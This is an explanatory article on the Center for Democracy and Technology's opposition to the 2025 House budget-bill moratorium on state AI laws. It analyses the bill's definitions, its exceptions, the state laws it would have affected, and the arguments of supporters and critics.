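# The Center for Democracy and Technology's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

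## The proposed moratorium and the organisation that opposed it

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added what became known as the AI moratorium to a large budget bill. The clause would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology-policy nonprofit in Washington, opposed it in every version. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the clause, on an amendment from the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, according to the law firm Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

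The moratorium was a response to a rush of state bills. Lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 of them by mid-May, according to a count by the pro-regulation Transparency Coalition cited in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the number of pending measures above 1,000 and argued that companies could not work under so many different rules. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that Thierer had suggested a moratorium the year before. House Republicans adopted both the idea and the argument about a "patchwork" of state rules.

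### CDT and its spokespeople

CDT was founded in 1994. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists almost 50 staff and describes its mission as advancing "civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age". It works on government surveillance, encryption, hiring software and the monitoring of schoolchildren, and since 2023 it has also run an AI Governance Lab that deals directly with AI companies. According to CDT's *Financials* page, its unaudited 2024 income was $10,535,921, with about $5.8 million from foundations and 24% from corporations. Some of the rest came from individuals and court settlements. On its donation page, *Our Work Has Never Been More Important*, CDT says that funders have no role in its policy decisions.

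The corporate share of CDT's funding matters because Google, Meta and OpenAI had all called for federal law to override state AI laws, according to *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts To Regulate AI* (2025), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress. CDT opposed those companies on this question, whatever its own corporate donors wanted.

Alexandra Reeve Givens was CDT's president and chief executive, and Travis Hall was its director for state engagement. Ariana Aboulafia spoke on disability rights. Eric Null spoke on the federal broadband fund that senators later tied the moratorium to. Matthew Scherer, a senior policy counsel on workers' rights, commented on the bill's definitions.

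### Why a ban on state laws was in a budget bill

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress often sets a national rule and forbids states to depart from it, but sometimes it removes state rules without replacing them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil gave two examples of this deregulatory kind: the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended state control of airline "rates, routes, or services", and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state taxes on internet access. In *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, Weil (2025) considered the AI moratorium far broader than either.

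An ordinary bill to this effect would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats to join them, according to *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), from the law blog Inside Global Tech. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for spending and tax bills, needs only a simple majority. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* attributes the choice of reconciliation to the experience of industry groups, which had sought a federal privacy law for years without ever finding 60 votes.

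Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which keeps out non-budgetary provisions. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change may not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. However, a provision with no budget effect of its own can stay in the bill if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does have an effect. Any senator may object to a provision. The presiding officer then rules, normally on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and overcoming an adverse ruling takes 60 votes.

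This explains the odd structure of Section 43201, which first gives the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI, then sets out the moratorium in subsection (c). At the committee's drafting session, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). In *Policy analysis*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Zweifel-Keegan reconstructed the argument that the government cannot modernise efficiently if conflicting state laws slow the spread of the products it wants to buy. Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to find this contrived.

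Weil doubted that the moratorium complied with the Byrd rule, and cited two rulings from 2021. The parliamentarian had then advised against a higher minimum wage and against legal status for some undocumented immigrants, although both would have moved federal money far more directly than a ban on state AI laws. Obernolte's argument is also weaker because the money was for one department's computer systems, while the ban covered AI products across the economy. The Byrd rule binds only the Senate, so the House could pass the clause without settling whether it complied. In June the parliamentarian let a rewritten version stay in the bill.

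### The ban and its definitions

Under the core provision of subsection (c) in the version of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) that the U.S. House of Representatives sent to the Senate, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any law of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium lasts ten years from the date of enactment. "Political subdivision" includes counties and cities and, on Scherer's reading, local school boards.

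Because the moratorium used the word "enforce", state legislatures could have kept passing AI laws and existing ones would have stayed on the books, but officials could not have enforced any of them until 2035. DLA Piper's lawyers found it unclear whether a state could then pursue violations committed during the ten years, which matters to a company deciding whether to comply in the meantime.

The drafters took their definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. They defined an AI model as a software component that implements AI, and an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs wholly or partly on AI.

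The definition of an automated decision system is the broadest. It covers any computational process that comes from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". It doesn't require AI in the everyday sense, so a credit score from a decades-old statistical formula would seem to qualify. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), a set of comments collected the day after the House vote, Scherer said that the wording would cover even minor decisions, such as scheduling a meeting or a shipment of goods. Hall likewise told PYMNTS, a business news site, that it would "permeate digital services".

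Some supporters agreed that the definitions were broad. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, thought the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to include advanced spreadsheets and databases. He argued that breadth does much less harm in a moratorium, where the only question is whether a state law singles out AI, than in a regulation, where businesses have to guess whether they are covered. His argument works only if the moratorium spares laws that treat AI like everything else, which depends on the exceptions.

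### The exceptions

Under a "rule of construction", the moratorium leaves alone any law that meets these conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning or procurement so that people adopt AI more easily;
- it places no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax and so on), unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with comparable functions; and
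- it charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

Supporters relied on the second condition, arguing that a general ban on deceptive practices would still apply to a chatbot as it does to any other product. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* called this a "crucial exception", and Obernolte told a House hearing that states could still use consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically.

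Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that, in ordinary usage, the "and" before the last condition means a law must meet all three to be exempt. A civil rights statute that treats AI and other technology exactly alike would still fail the first condition, because it was not passed to speed up the adoption of AI. Weil reached the same conclusion about both the committee's text and the House's.

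Reading "and" as "or" would not fix the clause, because a law aimed specifically at AI would then be exempt merely for charging no fee, and the moratorium would block very little. Supporters described a third reading, in which a law is exempt if it eases deployment or if it treats AI and non-AI systems alike. A court might have adopted that reading, but it does not follow from the wording alone.

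Supporters could also argue that a general law does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exception. Venzke countered that speed limits regulate cars even though they apply to every other vehicle as well. The drafting supports Venzke's reading, since an exception for generally applicable laws would be largely unnecessary if the ban never covered them.

Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports instead questioned the phrase "comparable functions". Realistic deepfakes and self-driving cars do things that no earlier technology did, so a court would have no non-AI system to compare them with. He expected litigation over such cases to take years.

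### What the House changed

The original wording is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated 11 May. Members changed the wording in several places before the floor vote.

| | Committee text | House-passed text |
|---|---|---|
| State laws caught | any law "regulating" AI | the state's own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI |
| Technology covered | no commerce limit | only what has "entered into interstate commerce" |
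| Meaning of "AI system" | lists "software" and "application" | omits both words |
| Laws that ease deployment | removing obstacles and streamlining procedures are separate conditions | either one meets the first condition |
| Criminal penalties | no exemption | provisions that carry one stay enforceable |
| $500 million available until | 30 September 2035 | 30 September 2034 |

The reference to interstate commerce ties the ban to the constitutional power Congress would have had to rely on. It probably narrowed the ban only slightly, since most commercial software crosses state lines, though a tool that a state agency builds for its own use might not be covered. Dropping "software" changed less than it appears to, because the separate definition of an AI model still covers software. Read literally, the committee's text required an exempt law's primary purpose to be both removing obstacles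 and streamlining procedures. The change to the first condition fixed that absurd requirement, but the drafters kept the more consequential "and".

The exemption for criminal penalties was the one substantial concession. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that it followed consultation with consumer protection groups and was meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material and other criminal abuses of AI. It covered a provision only "to the extent" that violating it carried a criminal penalty, so it would not have protected purely civil rules. Venzke doubted that it would help civil rights or consumer protection laws, which states enforce mainly through civil suits.

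### The House votes

The committee released its text on 11 May and began work on it two days later. Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, moved to delete the moratorium and lost. IAPP reported that the committee advanced the provision 29–24 early on 14 May, while The Markup reported a 30–24 vote on the budget bill that contained it. These may well be different votes, since Bloomberg Government's *GOP Approves Spectrum Sales, AI Spending in Trump Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the committee approved the communications portion separately early that morning. The Center for American Progress noted that the committee had held no hearing on the moratorium beforehand and scheduled one on AI regulation for the following week.

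On 16 May the House Budget Committee voted down the reconciliation bill, but the setback lasted only a few days. The Rules Committee then added the criminal-penalty exemption and rejected an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium. On 22 May the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. The debate had focused far more on taxes and spending than on AI, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought about state AI laws.

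### CDT's interventions, May to July 2025

CDT acted several times between the committee's vote and the Senate's decision on 1 July. The June entries come from CDT's newsletter to its supporters (CDT, 2025).

- **19 May:** a coalition letter to House leaders and members of Congress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), apparently the one that CDT's newsletter calls its "initial letter".
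- **23 May:** Scherer's published comments on the House text.
- **Earlier in June:** a letter with more than 50 other groups on automated decision systems and marginalised communities.
- **By 26 June:** an opinion article by Aboulafia and Hall on people with disabilities.
- **By 26 June:** a statement by Null on the Senate's broadband version.
- **25 June:** a letter to Senate leaders with dozens of other groups.
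- **26 June:** the newsletter itself, under the heading "CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws".

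## Which state laws CDT said would become unenforceable

CDT said the moratorium would stop states from enforcing laws written specifically for AI. It said the moratorium would also endanger general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection whenever a case involved an AI system. Supporters of the moratorium largely accepted the first claim, and some welcomed that outcome, but they rejected the second.

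Both claims depend on how much software the bill covered. Hall's remark that automated decision systems "permeate digital services" comes from The Verge's *Republicans push for a decadelong ban on states regulating AI* (2025), where the examples were search results, mapping directions, health diagnoses and risk analyses for criminal sentencing. (PYMNTS's *House Budget Bill’s Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) repeated the remark as if Hall had been describing the bill's language, but Hall was talking about the systems.)

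### Laws written for AI

CDT signed a letter to the Senate that gives several examples, *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, dated 12 June 2025. The letter is from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, and its other signatories included the ACLU, the NAACP and several trade unions.

Colorado, Washington and Virginia, for example, had passed laws requiring independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition. The signatories feared that untested systems would lead to false arrests, as had already happened in Detroit, and noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by the technology were Black. They wrote that "a broad reading" of the bill "could" block these laws, which was more cautious than necessary. A system that reports a likely match issues a "classification"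 that influences a human decision, and an accuracy standard is a "performance" requirement, a term used in the second condition of the exception. A state might have argued that a particular tool had never entered interstate commerce, but it could hardly have done so if the police had bought the tool from a company in another state.

The signatories wrote that the moratorium "will also prevent the enforcement" of laws in Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico that require disclosure of AI in political ads. This was too confident, because a court could have found that such laws regulate advertising rather than AI. The House text would also have exempted any disclosure rule to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty.

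Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that promotes AI oversight and opposed the moratorium, published a more systematic analysis on 6 June. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) examined 16 state laws and rated how likely the moratorium was to void each one.

| Rating | State laws | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (6) | Colorado's AI Act; Illinois laws on AI in employment and in video interviews; Utah's AI disclosure law; California laws on labelling AI content and on training data | They place duties directly on people who develop or use AI |
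| Possible (8) | Texas's privacy law; Maine's limits on facial recognition; children's online safety laws in New York, Connecticut and Utah; Wisconsin's rule on political ads; Virginia's law on synthetic media; Tennessee's law on voice and likeness | AI is not clearly their subject, or they regulate what people do with its output |
| Unlikely (2) | California and New Hampshire laws on state agencies' own use of AI | They have no apparent connection with interstate commerce |

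The two "unlikely" ratings may be too optimistic. New Hampshire bars its agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public, and an agency could easily break that rule with a commercial product from another state. Haykel considered outside contracts when rating Maine's law, and the same reasoning seems to apply to New Hampshire's.

Scherer gave more everyday examples in the comments that Hendrix collected. Scherer said a school board could not stop students from using chatbots to write their papers, and a state could not require a human to review an AI-recommended treatment before a hospital provided it. Both rules restrict AI specifically, so the moratorium's text supports Scherer's reading. A school could probably have kept a rule against handing in anyone else's work, if general rules survived at all.

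### The effects on disabled people

A week after the letter, Aboulafia and Hall (2025), in *The Proposed AI Moratorium Will Harm People with Disabilities. Here’s How*, set out four kinds of harm that state laws could reduce:

- Automated hiring tools, such as video interviews and personality assessments, are disproportionately likely to screen out disabled applicants, according to earlier CDT research.
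- Facial recognition often fails for blind people and people with facial differences, partly because developers train it on data that leaves them out. Some schools use it in their testing software, so the failure can keep a student from taking a test.
- Tenant-screening scores can count medical debt against an applicant, and disabled people are twice as likely as others to have medical debt that is past due.
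- Surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices, may also harm disabled people disproportionately.

These are good reasons to regulate the tools, but the moratorium would have removed existing protections in only some of these cases. States had already passed laws on AI in hiring and on facial recognition, particularly its use in policing. For housing and pricing, Aboulafia and Hall cited proposed bills. A disabled tenant would therefore have lost the chance of a new protection for ten years, which is a real harm but a less certain one than losing an existing protection.

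For the laws already passed, CDT relied on Haykel's ratings of Colorado's AI Act and Illinois's employment law. The two laws raise different questions under the moratorium bill.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in May 2024, requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats protected groups unfairly. They must also carry out impact assessments and adopt risk management policies. The law had not taken effect when the Senate voted on the moratorium.

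This law is specific to AI, and none of the exceptions applies. It fails the first condition because its purpose is to limit risky uses of AI, and the second because its duties do not apply to comparable non-AI systems. The exemption for criminal penalties does not cover it because it imposes civil liability. A court would have had little to decide, except perhaps whether a system built and used only within Colorado had "entered into interstate commerce".

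CDT's Scherer served on the state's AI task force, and CDT published a guide to the law that also described the changes it thought consumers and workers needed.

Supporters of the moratorium agreed that it would probably block Colorado's law, and they welcomed this. In Reason's *The Senate Is One Step Closer To Passing a 10-Year Moratorium*, Thierer called the law a prime example of "costly mandates". Chilson objected to a clause that counts calculators and spellcheckers as AI when they become a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and called a moratorium that stopped Colorado from regulating spellcheckers "a good thing".

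The Leadership Conference letter presented the loss of this law as an affront to Colorado's voters. But Jared Polis, the governor who signed it, supported suspending state AI laws for several years while Congress wrote a national law. State legislators were also debating a major overhaul, according to Exformation's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025). Colorado's law is CDT's clearest example of one the moratorium would have stopped, though it is weaker as an example of a law its own state was content with.

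### Illinois's employment law

Illinois HB 3773, enacted in August 2024, is harder to classify because it amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, an older and more general statute. The bill bars employers from using AI in employment decisions if this causes discrimination against protected groups or if the AI uses zip codes as a proxy for those groups. Employers must also notify employees when they use AI in these decisions.

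Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void Illinois's amendment to its Human Rights Act, because the amendment restricts the use of AI and requires disclosures about it. Illinois could have replied that it was only applying an old ban on discrimination to a new tool. A court would then have had to decide whether to consider the amendment alone or the whole act as amended. Haykel raised this question about Tennessee's law on voice and likeness, which also amends an older statute, and could not predict how courts would answer it.

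A court that looked at the amendment alone would see a law that singles out AI, but one that looked at the whole Act might treat the ban on discriminatory AI as part of a general requirement that applies "in the same manner" to other hiring methods. The duty to notify employees and the rule on zip codes would probably be unenforceable either way, because they apply only when an employer uses AI.

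Without the amendment, a rejected applicant might still have had a case, since the rest of the Human Rights Act bans discrimination. But the applicant could rely on the rest of the Act only if the moratorium spared general laws, and CDT and the moratorium's supporters disagreed about whether it did.

### The dispute over general laws

CDT repeated its second claim in several forms. According to Reason, it warned that the moratorium could block "even basic consumer protection and anti-fraud laws" in cases involving AI. Aboulafia and Hall wrote that the bill "appears to further endanger" general consumer protection and civil rights laws. The signatories of the 12 June letter made the same point and cited an article by David Brody, a civil rights lawyer. Brody (2025), in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, reached the broadest reading of the bill in four steps:

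1. A state "enforces" a law whenever its courts apply it, even in a lawsuit between two private parties. Brody relied here on *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a private defamation suit because a state court had applied state law.
2. A general law "regulates" AI as soon as someone applies it to AI, as Venzke also argued.
3. An automated decision system is "any meaningful use of a computer", because almost all software analyses data and produces an output that people use in decisions.
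4. Because of the "and" in the exception, almost no civil law qualifies for it.

Brody concluded that states would be unable to enforce civil law, including contract and medical malpractice law, wherever someone had made meaningful use of a computer.

The third step is the weakest. If every meaningful use of a computer were an automated decision system, the separate definitions of AI models and AI systems would be almost pointless, and courts generally try to avoid readings that make parts of a statute redundant. Courts also sometimes presume that Congress does not mean to displace states' traditional powers unless it clearly says so. But CDT's claim about general laws does not need the third step. A machine-learning system that a landlord uses to score tenants is covered on any reading, so the second and fourth steps are enough to put a general civil rights law at risk. Both steps rest on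 ordinary meanings of "regulating" and "and".

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the supporters' reply simply: "Privacy laws, consumer protection rules, and fraud statutes still apply to AI companies." The same Exformation article described the moratorium as only stopping states from creating new, AI-only regulations. That is wrong, because the ban also covered existing laws, such as Colorado's and Illinois's.

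Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Thierer made a more careful case in their guide for the R Street Institute. They separated general laws from provisions within them that single out AI. If a state amended its general privacy law to require impact assessments only from companies using AI, the moratorium could block the amendment without affecting the rest of the law. They acknowledged that the bill did not define "regulating", and that this omission and the phrase "comparable functions" could lead to litigation.

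They also quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's advice that the state's existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI. Nobody disputed that, and it doesn't answer CDT's objection, because the question was whether the moratorium would let states keep enforcing those laws.

Frazier and Thierer's advice on how states could adapt has a bigger problem. They suggested that a state might strengthen its anti-discrimination rules "for all automated decision-making systems" instead of passing a law on AI-driven discrimination in lending. The stronger rules would probably fail too, because automated decision systems are one of the three things the bill stops states from regulating, and the exception covers only rules that also apply to comparable systems that are neither AI nor automated decision systems. Thierer had told Hendrix that the moratorium would "rightly limit"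 new state rules on automated decision-making.

Still, some of the moratorium's opponents shared the supporters' reading. Jake Karr of New York University School of Law called the provision "a bad law" and said its standard for general laws was confusing, but he thought it "would seem to carve out" general laws.

On 25 June the office of Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a revised text that put "or" between the exception clauses. In an update to *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues* (2025), Brody wrote that the change appeared to let states enforce general laws. The change is good evidence that the drafters wanted to spare those laws, and it suggests that the critics had found a fault in the earlier wording. That wording was still in place when CDT signed the 12 June letter and when Aboulafia and Hall wrote their article.

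### A privacy law and an anti-fraud law

The moratorium could have made part of Texas's HB 4, a general privacy law from 2023, unenforceable while leaving the rest in force. The law gives Texans the right to see, correct and delete the personal data that businesses hold about them. They can also opt out of "profiling" that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The law defines profiling as solely automated processing that evaluates or predicts aspects of a person.

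HB 4 as a whole is not specific to AI, but if "and" has its ordinary meaning, the exception would not have protected it, because the law's purpose is not to help people deploy AI. Texas would then have had to argue that a privacy law does not "regulate" AI. On the supporters' reading, the rights to see, correct and delete data would have remained enforceable because they apply regardless of the technology a business uses.

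The right to opt out of profiling is more vulnerable, because it concerns only automated processing and so has no obvious non-AI counterpart. For this reason, Haykel rated it "possible" that HB 4 would become unenforceable. A court might have limited the moratorium to laws that are mainly about AI, but Haykel thought this would conflict with the plain meaning of the text. Daniel Cochrane similarly warned on Fox News that the bill might block parts of state privacy laws that restrict the use of algorithms to predict consumers' behaviour.

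The supporters have an easier case with a general anti-fraud law because it meets the second condition. Such a law would be at risk only if a court decided both that applying it to a chatbot counts as "regulating" AI and that a law must meet all three conditions to be exempt.

The House text exempted criminal penalties, so criminal fraud laws would have remained enforceable whatever a court decided on those points. Haykel noted that the version the Senate Commerce Committee released on 5 June left out this exemption, so CDT had more reason to worry about fraud by the time of the 12 June letter.

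### Where CDT overstated its case

CDT had good reason to say that the moratorium endangered general laws, but some of the statements it made or signed went further.

The 12 June letter said that the moratorium could "completely eliminate consumer privacy laws". Even with "could", this is too strong, because privacy laws also cover conduct that does not involve AI, such as a shop selling its customers' addresses, and states could still have enforced them against that conduct. The moratorium would come close to eliminating these laws only if, as in Brody's third step, almost all computing counted as automated decision-making. The letter adopted that step without qualification when it said that the ban would extend to "any computerized system".

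In its June newsletter, CDT said the House version would prevent states from enforcing "any laws" that protect people against harms caused by AI, but it exempted criminal penalties. Aboulafia and Hall made a smaller mistake when they wrote of "prohibiting state lawmakers from passing AI bills", since the ban covered only enforcement.

Aboulafia and Hall also wrote that organisations using AI would become "truly unaccountable". The Leadership Conference letter warned that the public would be "left without redress" when an AI system denied someone life-saving care. Both statements leave out federal law, which the moratorium did not affect. Aboulafia and Hall themselves acknowledged that the Americans with Disabilities Act gives disabled people some recourse against discrimination by AI.

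But federal law would have filled only part of the gap. Brody pointed out that it lets shops refuse to serve women, which most states forbid, and that there is no comprehensive federal privacy law.

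## CDT's objection that no federal law would replace the state laws

CDT objected that the moratorium would block state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Companies that ask Congress to preempt state law usually want a national rule in return. In their long campaign for a federal privacy law, for example, they wanted what MultiState called "a single national standard". Such a standard may be weaker than the strictest state law, but it still gives people some protection and tells companies what to do. Section 43201 gave AI companies no duties and put no regulator in charge of them.

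### Hall's objection

CDT's Hall wasn't surprised that Congress wanted to override state AI laws, since many people had been hoping for a federal law that would do so. In Gross's *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years* (2025), published by States Newsroom the day after the committee vote, Hall said that "the complete lack of any regulatory structure" to replace state law felt "very different and new", and called it an "abdication of responsibility".

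Blocking state laws without a federal replacement was not entirely new. In a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson on 20 May, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group, cited two precedents from the 1990s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 supports Hall's objection, because it contains a large body of federal rules that a federal agency enforces. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is closer to the moratorium, since Congress put no federal tax in place of the state ones. But job applicants lose protection when a state cannot enforce a rule on hiring software, which is a different harm from a state's loss of tax revenue.

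Most of the moratorium's supporters thought AI needed some rules. "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," Obernolte said at the committee's drafting session, arguing that the job belonged to Congress. By his own account, there should have been a federal law, but the bill did not contain one. Removing state rules without replacing them can be defensible if no rule is needed, which was roughly Congress's view of air fares in 1978, when it left them to competition.

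Hall warned of "a lawless and unaccountable zone" in an email quoted in Route Fifty's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). This warning again leaves out general federal laws, which the trade group expected the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to enforce. Hall's statement to States Newsroom is more accurate, because those agencies had no federal regulatory structure for AI.

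On 20 May Hall also published a CDT blog post, *Throw the AI Regulations Ban Out With the Byrd Bath Water*. In its 30 May newsletter, *What Can AI Do For You?* (2025), CDT said the post explained why the provision was inappropriate "as a procedural matter" and should not move forward. Hall had already told States Newsroom that lawmakers would struggle to justify a moratorium in a budget item about ageing computer systems.

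Because of the Byrd rule, House Republicans could hardly have added federal AI rules to the budget bill to replace the state laws, even if they had wanted to. Those rules would have had to wait for a later bill, which would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

### The letter of 19 May

On 19 May, CDT and more than 140 other groups sent House leaders a letter organised by the advocacy group Demand Progress. They asked Congress to reject the moratorium outright, and wrote that Americans deserve "both meaningful federal protections and the ability of their states to lead". The signatories included nurses' unions, school superintendents, Mozilla and Greenpeace, and they acknowledged that they would disagree about other parts of the budget bill.

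Because the request included the word "both," a federal law that overrode stronger state laws would not have met it. The lack of a federal law was therefore only part of the signatories' objection. In June, CDT wrote that there was "no acceptable version" of a moratorium, which leaves open whether it would accept preemption by a strong federal law.

The signatories listed harms that AI had already caused:

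- chatbots had held sexualised conversations with minors and encouraged some to hurt themselves or others;
- AI programs had made biased decisions about health care; and
- deepfakes had victimised thousands of women and girls.

They also warned of larger dangers, such as AI that helps people attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. States were already acting on some of the documented harms. In the same month, according to MultiState, South Carolina's governor signed a bill on sexual deepfakes and New York's governor signed rules for AI companions.

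Deepfakes are also a partial exception to the charge that Congress had done nothing. On the day of the letter, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. CDT was critical of the law, which Becca Branum of CDT had described on a podcast as a major threat to free speech online.

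The signatories also made a weaker argument, that the moratorium contradicted a Trump administration memo meant to protect people from "high impact" AI in areas such as employment and lending. The memo covers federal agencies' own use of AI, so it would not have protected anyone from a private employer or lender.

The letter's argument about transparency is more important, because it holds even if general laws would have survived the moratorium, as supporters claimed. The signatories wrote that the moratorium would often make it "virtually impossible" for state regulators to learn enough about an AI system to enforce those laws. For example, if a landlord's screening software rejects disabled applicants more often than others, a regulator can't bring a discrimination case without knowing that the landlord used the software, what data went into it and how its results differed between groups.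 Regulators get that information through disclosure and record-keeping rules, which the moratorium would have blocked where they applied only to AI.

Thierer's original moratorium proposal suggested that states could still require transparency, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional*, but the House text listed "documentation" among the requirements that states could not impose. A regulator who had already opened a case could probably still have demanded documents from the landlord. But a regulator needs a reason to open a case, and a rejected tenant may never learn that software was involved.

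The signatories also argued that regulation would help the AI industry. Holding companies accountable for harm "ultimately spurs innovation and adoption of new technologies", they wrote, because people use what they have reason to trust. Their evidence was a brief reference to the industrial revolution and the car. Safety rules may well have made people more willing to buy cars, but that doesn't show that any particular state AI law would have a similar effect. The Consumer Technology Association also relied mainly on a favourable example when it argued the opposite, saying that the commercial internet had flourished because Congress held the states back.

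### The supporters' case

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee and introduced the moratorium, said it was needed to resolve a patchwork of state regulation, according to The Markup. The trade group explained in its letter why a patchwork might be harmful. A company that sells software nationwide has to find out what each state requires, and the legal work costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs a large company. The group, which said 80% of its members were small businesses, argued that only the largest companies could afford to follow 50 sets of rules.

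The association also used this argument to answer critics such as Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the ban "a giveaway to Big Tech". The association is probably right that a given rule burdens a small company more, but some state proposals were aimed at large ones. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests only for costly AI models, which few start-ups can build. Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted preemption too, so the patchwork of state laws was evidently a problem for large companies as well.

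Supporters of the moratorium could cite an estimate by California's privacy regulator that one state rule would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. Reason quoted the longer-term estimates of average costs of about $1 billion a year and job losses peaking at roughly 126,000 by 2030.

These large numbers measure the cost of one rule in one state. A federal rule with the same requirements would also be expensive, so the estimate is better evidence against strict regulation than against a patchwork of state laws. The agency itself opposed the moratorium. In a letter excerpted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), it said the moratorium "seeks to strip away many crucial" protections.

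Supporters also appealed to competition with China. Thierer told Route Fifty that a moratorium would give the AI market time to grow and help American companies compete, and the trade group warned that the United States would "cede the future to China" if it regulated AI "into paralysis". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate committee earlier in May that light regulation contributed to the company's success. Hall replied that the race with China should not become "a race to the bottom". None of them showed how much state laws were slowing American companies down, which would depend on the laws each state had passed.

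Supporters answered CDT's main objection by arguing that a moratorium would give Congress time. The association described it as "pausing state-level fragmentation while Congress develops a risk-based federal framework", and Thierer said such a framework was "desperately needed". But the bill did not require Congress to write one. The ban would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress acted, and companies already free of state AI rules would have had less reason to accept federal ones. If the drafters had made the ban expire after a year or two unless Congress passed a national law, companies would have had more reason to accept federal rules.

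Hall told States Newsroom that industry pressure and President Trump's deregulatory stance would prevent an effective federal law, and that states were "stepping into that vacuum themselves". In May, forty state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a federal framework on high-risk AI that would supplement state laws.

### Bills and laws

Both sides used the number of state bills as evidence. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted at least 550 AI bills in 2025, across 45 states and Puerto Rico. Hall counted more than 500 proposals, which he said the budget bill would "unequivocally block", according to PYMNTS. The trade group cited more than 1,000, the same figure Thierer used, as proof of the burden on companies. The totals presumably differ because people disagree about what counts as an AI bill.

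All of these figures are for proposals, and most bills never become law. Inside Global Tech wrote in May 2025 that states were considering hundreds of AI laws that year but had enacted only dozens since the start of 2024. Some proposals also become much weaker as legislators amend them. Connecticut legislators, for example, had just removed many of the documentation and anti-discrimination duties from their main AI bill, SB 2.

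The number of laws in force is a better measure of the burden on companies in May 2025 and of what residents would have lost immediately. Both were far smaller than the bill counts suggest. The counts are more useful as a sign of what states might enact over ten years, though many of the bills would have failed even without the moratorium.

### Federal legislation by December 2026

More than eighteen months after the House vote, Congress has still not passed the national framework that supporters said the moratorium would make time for. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). House committees had approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

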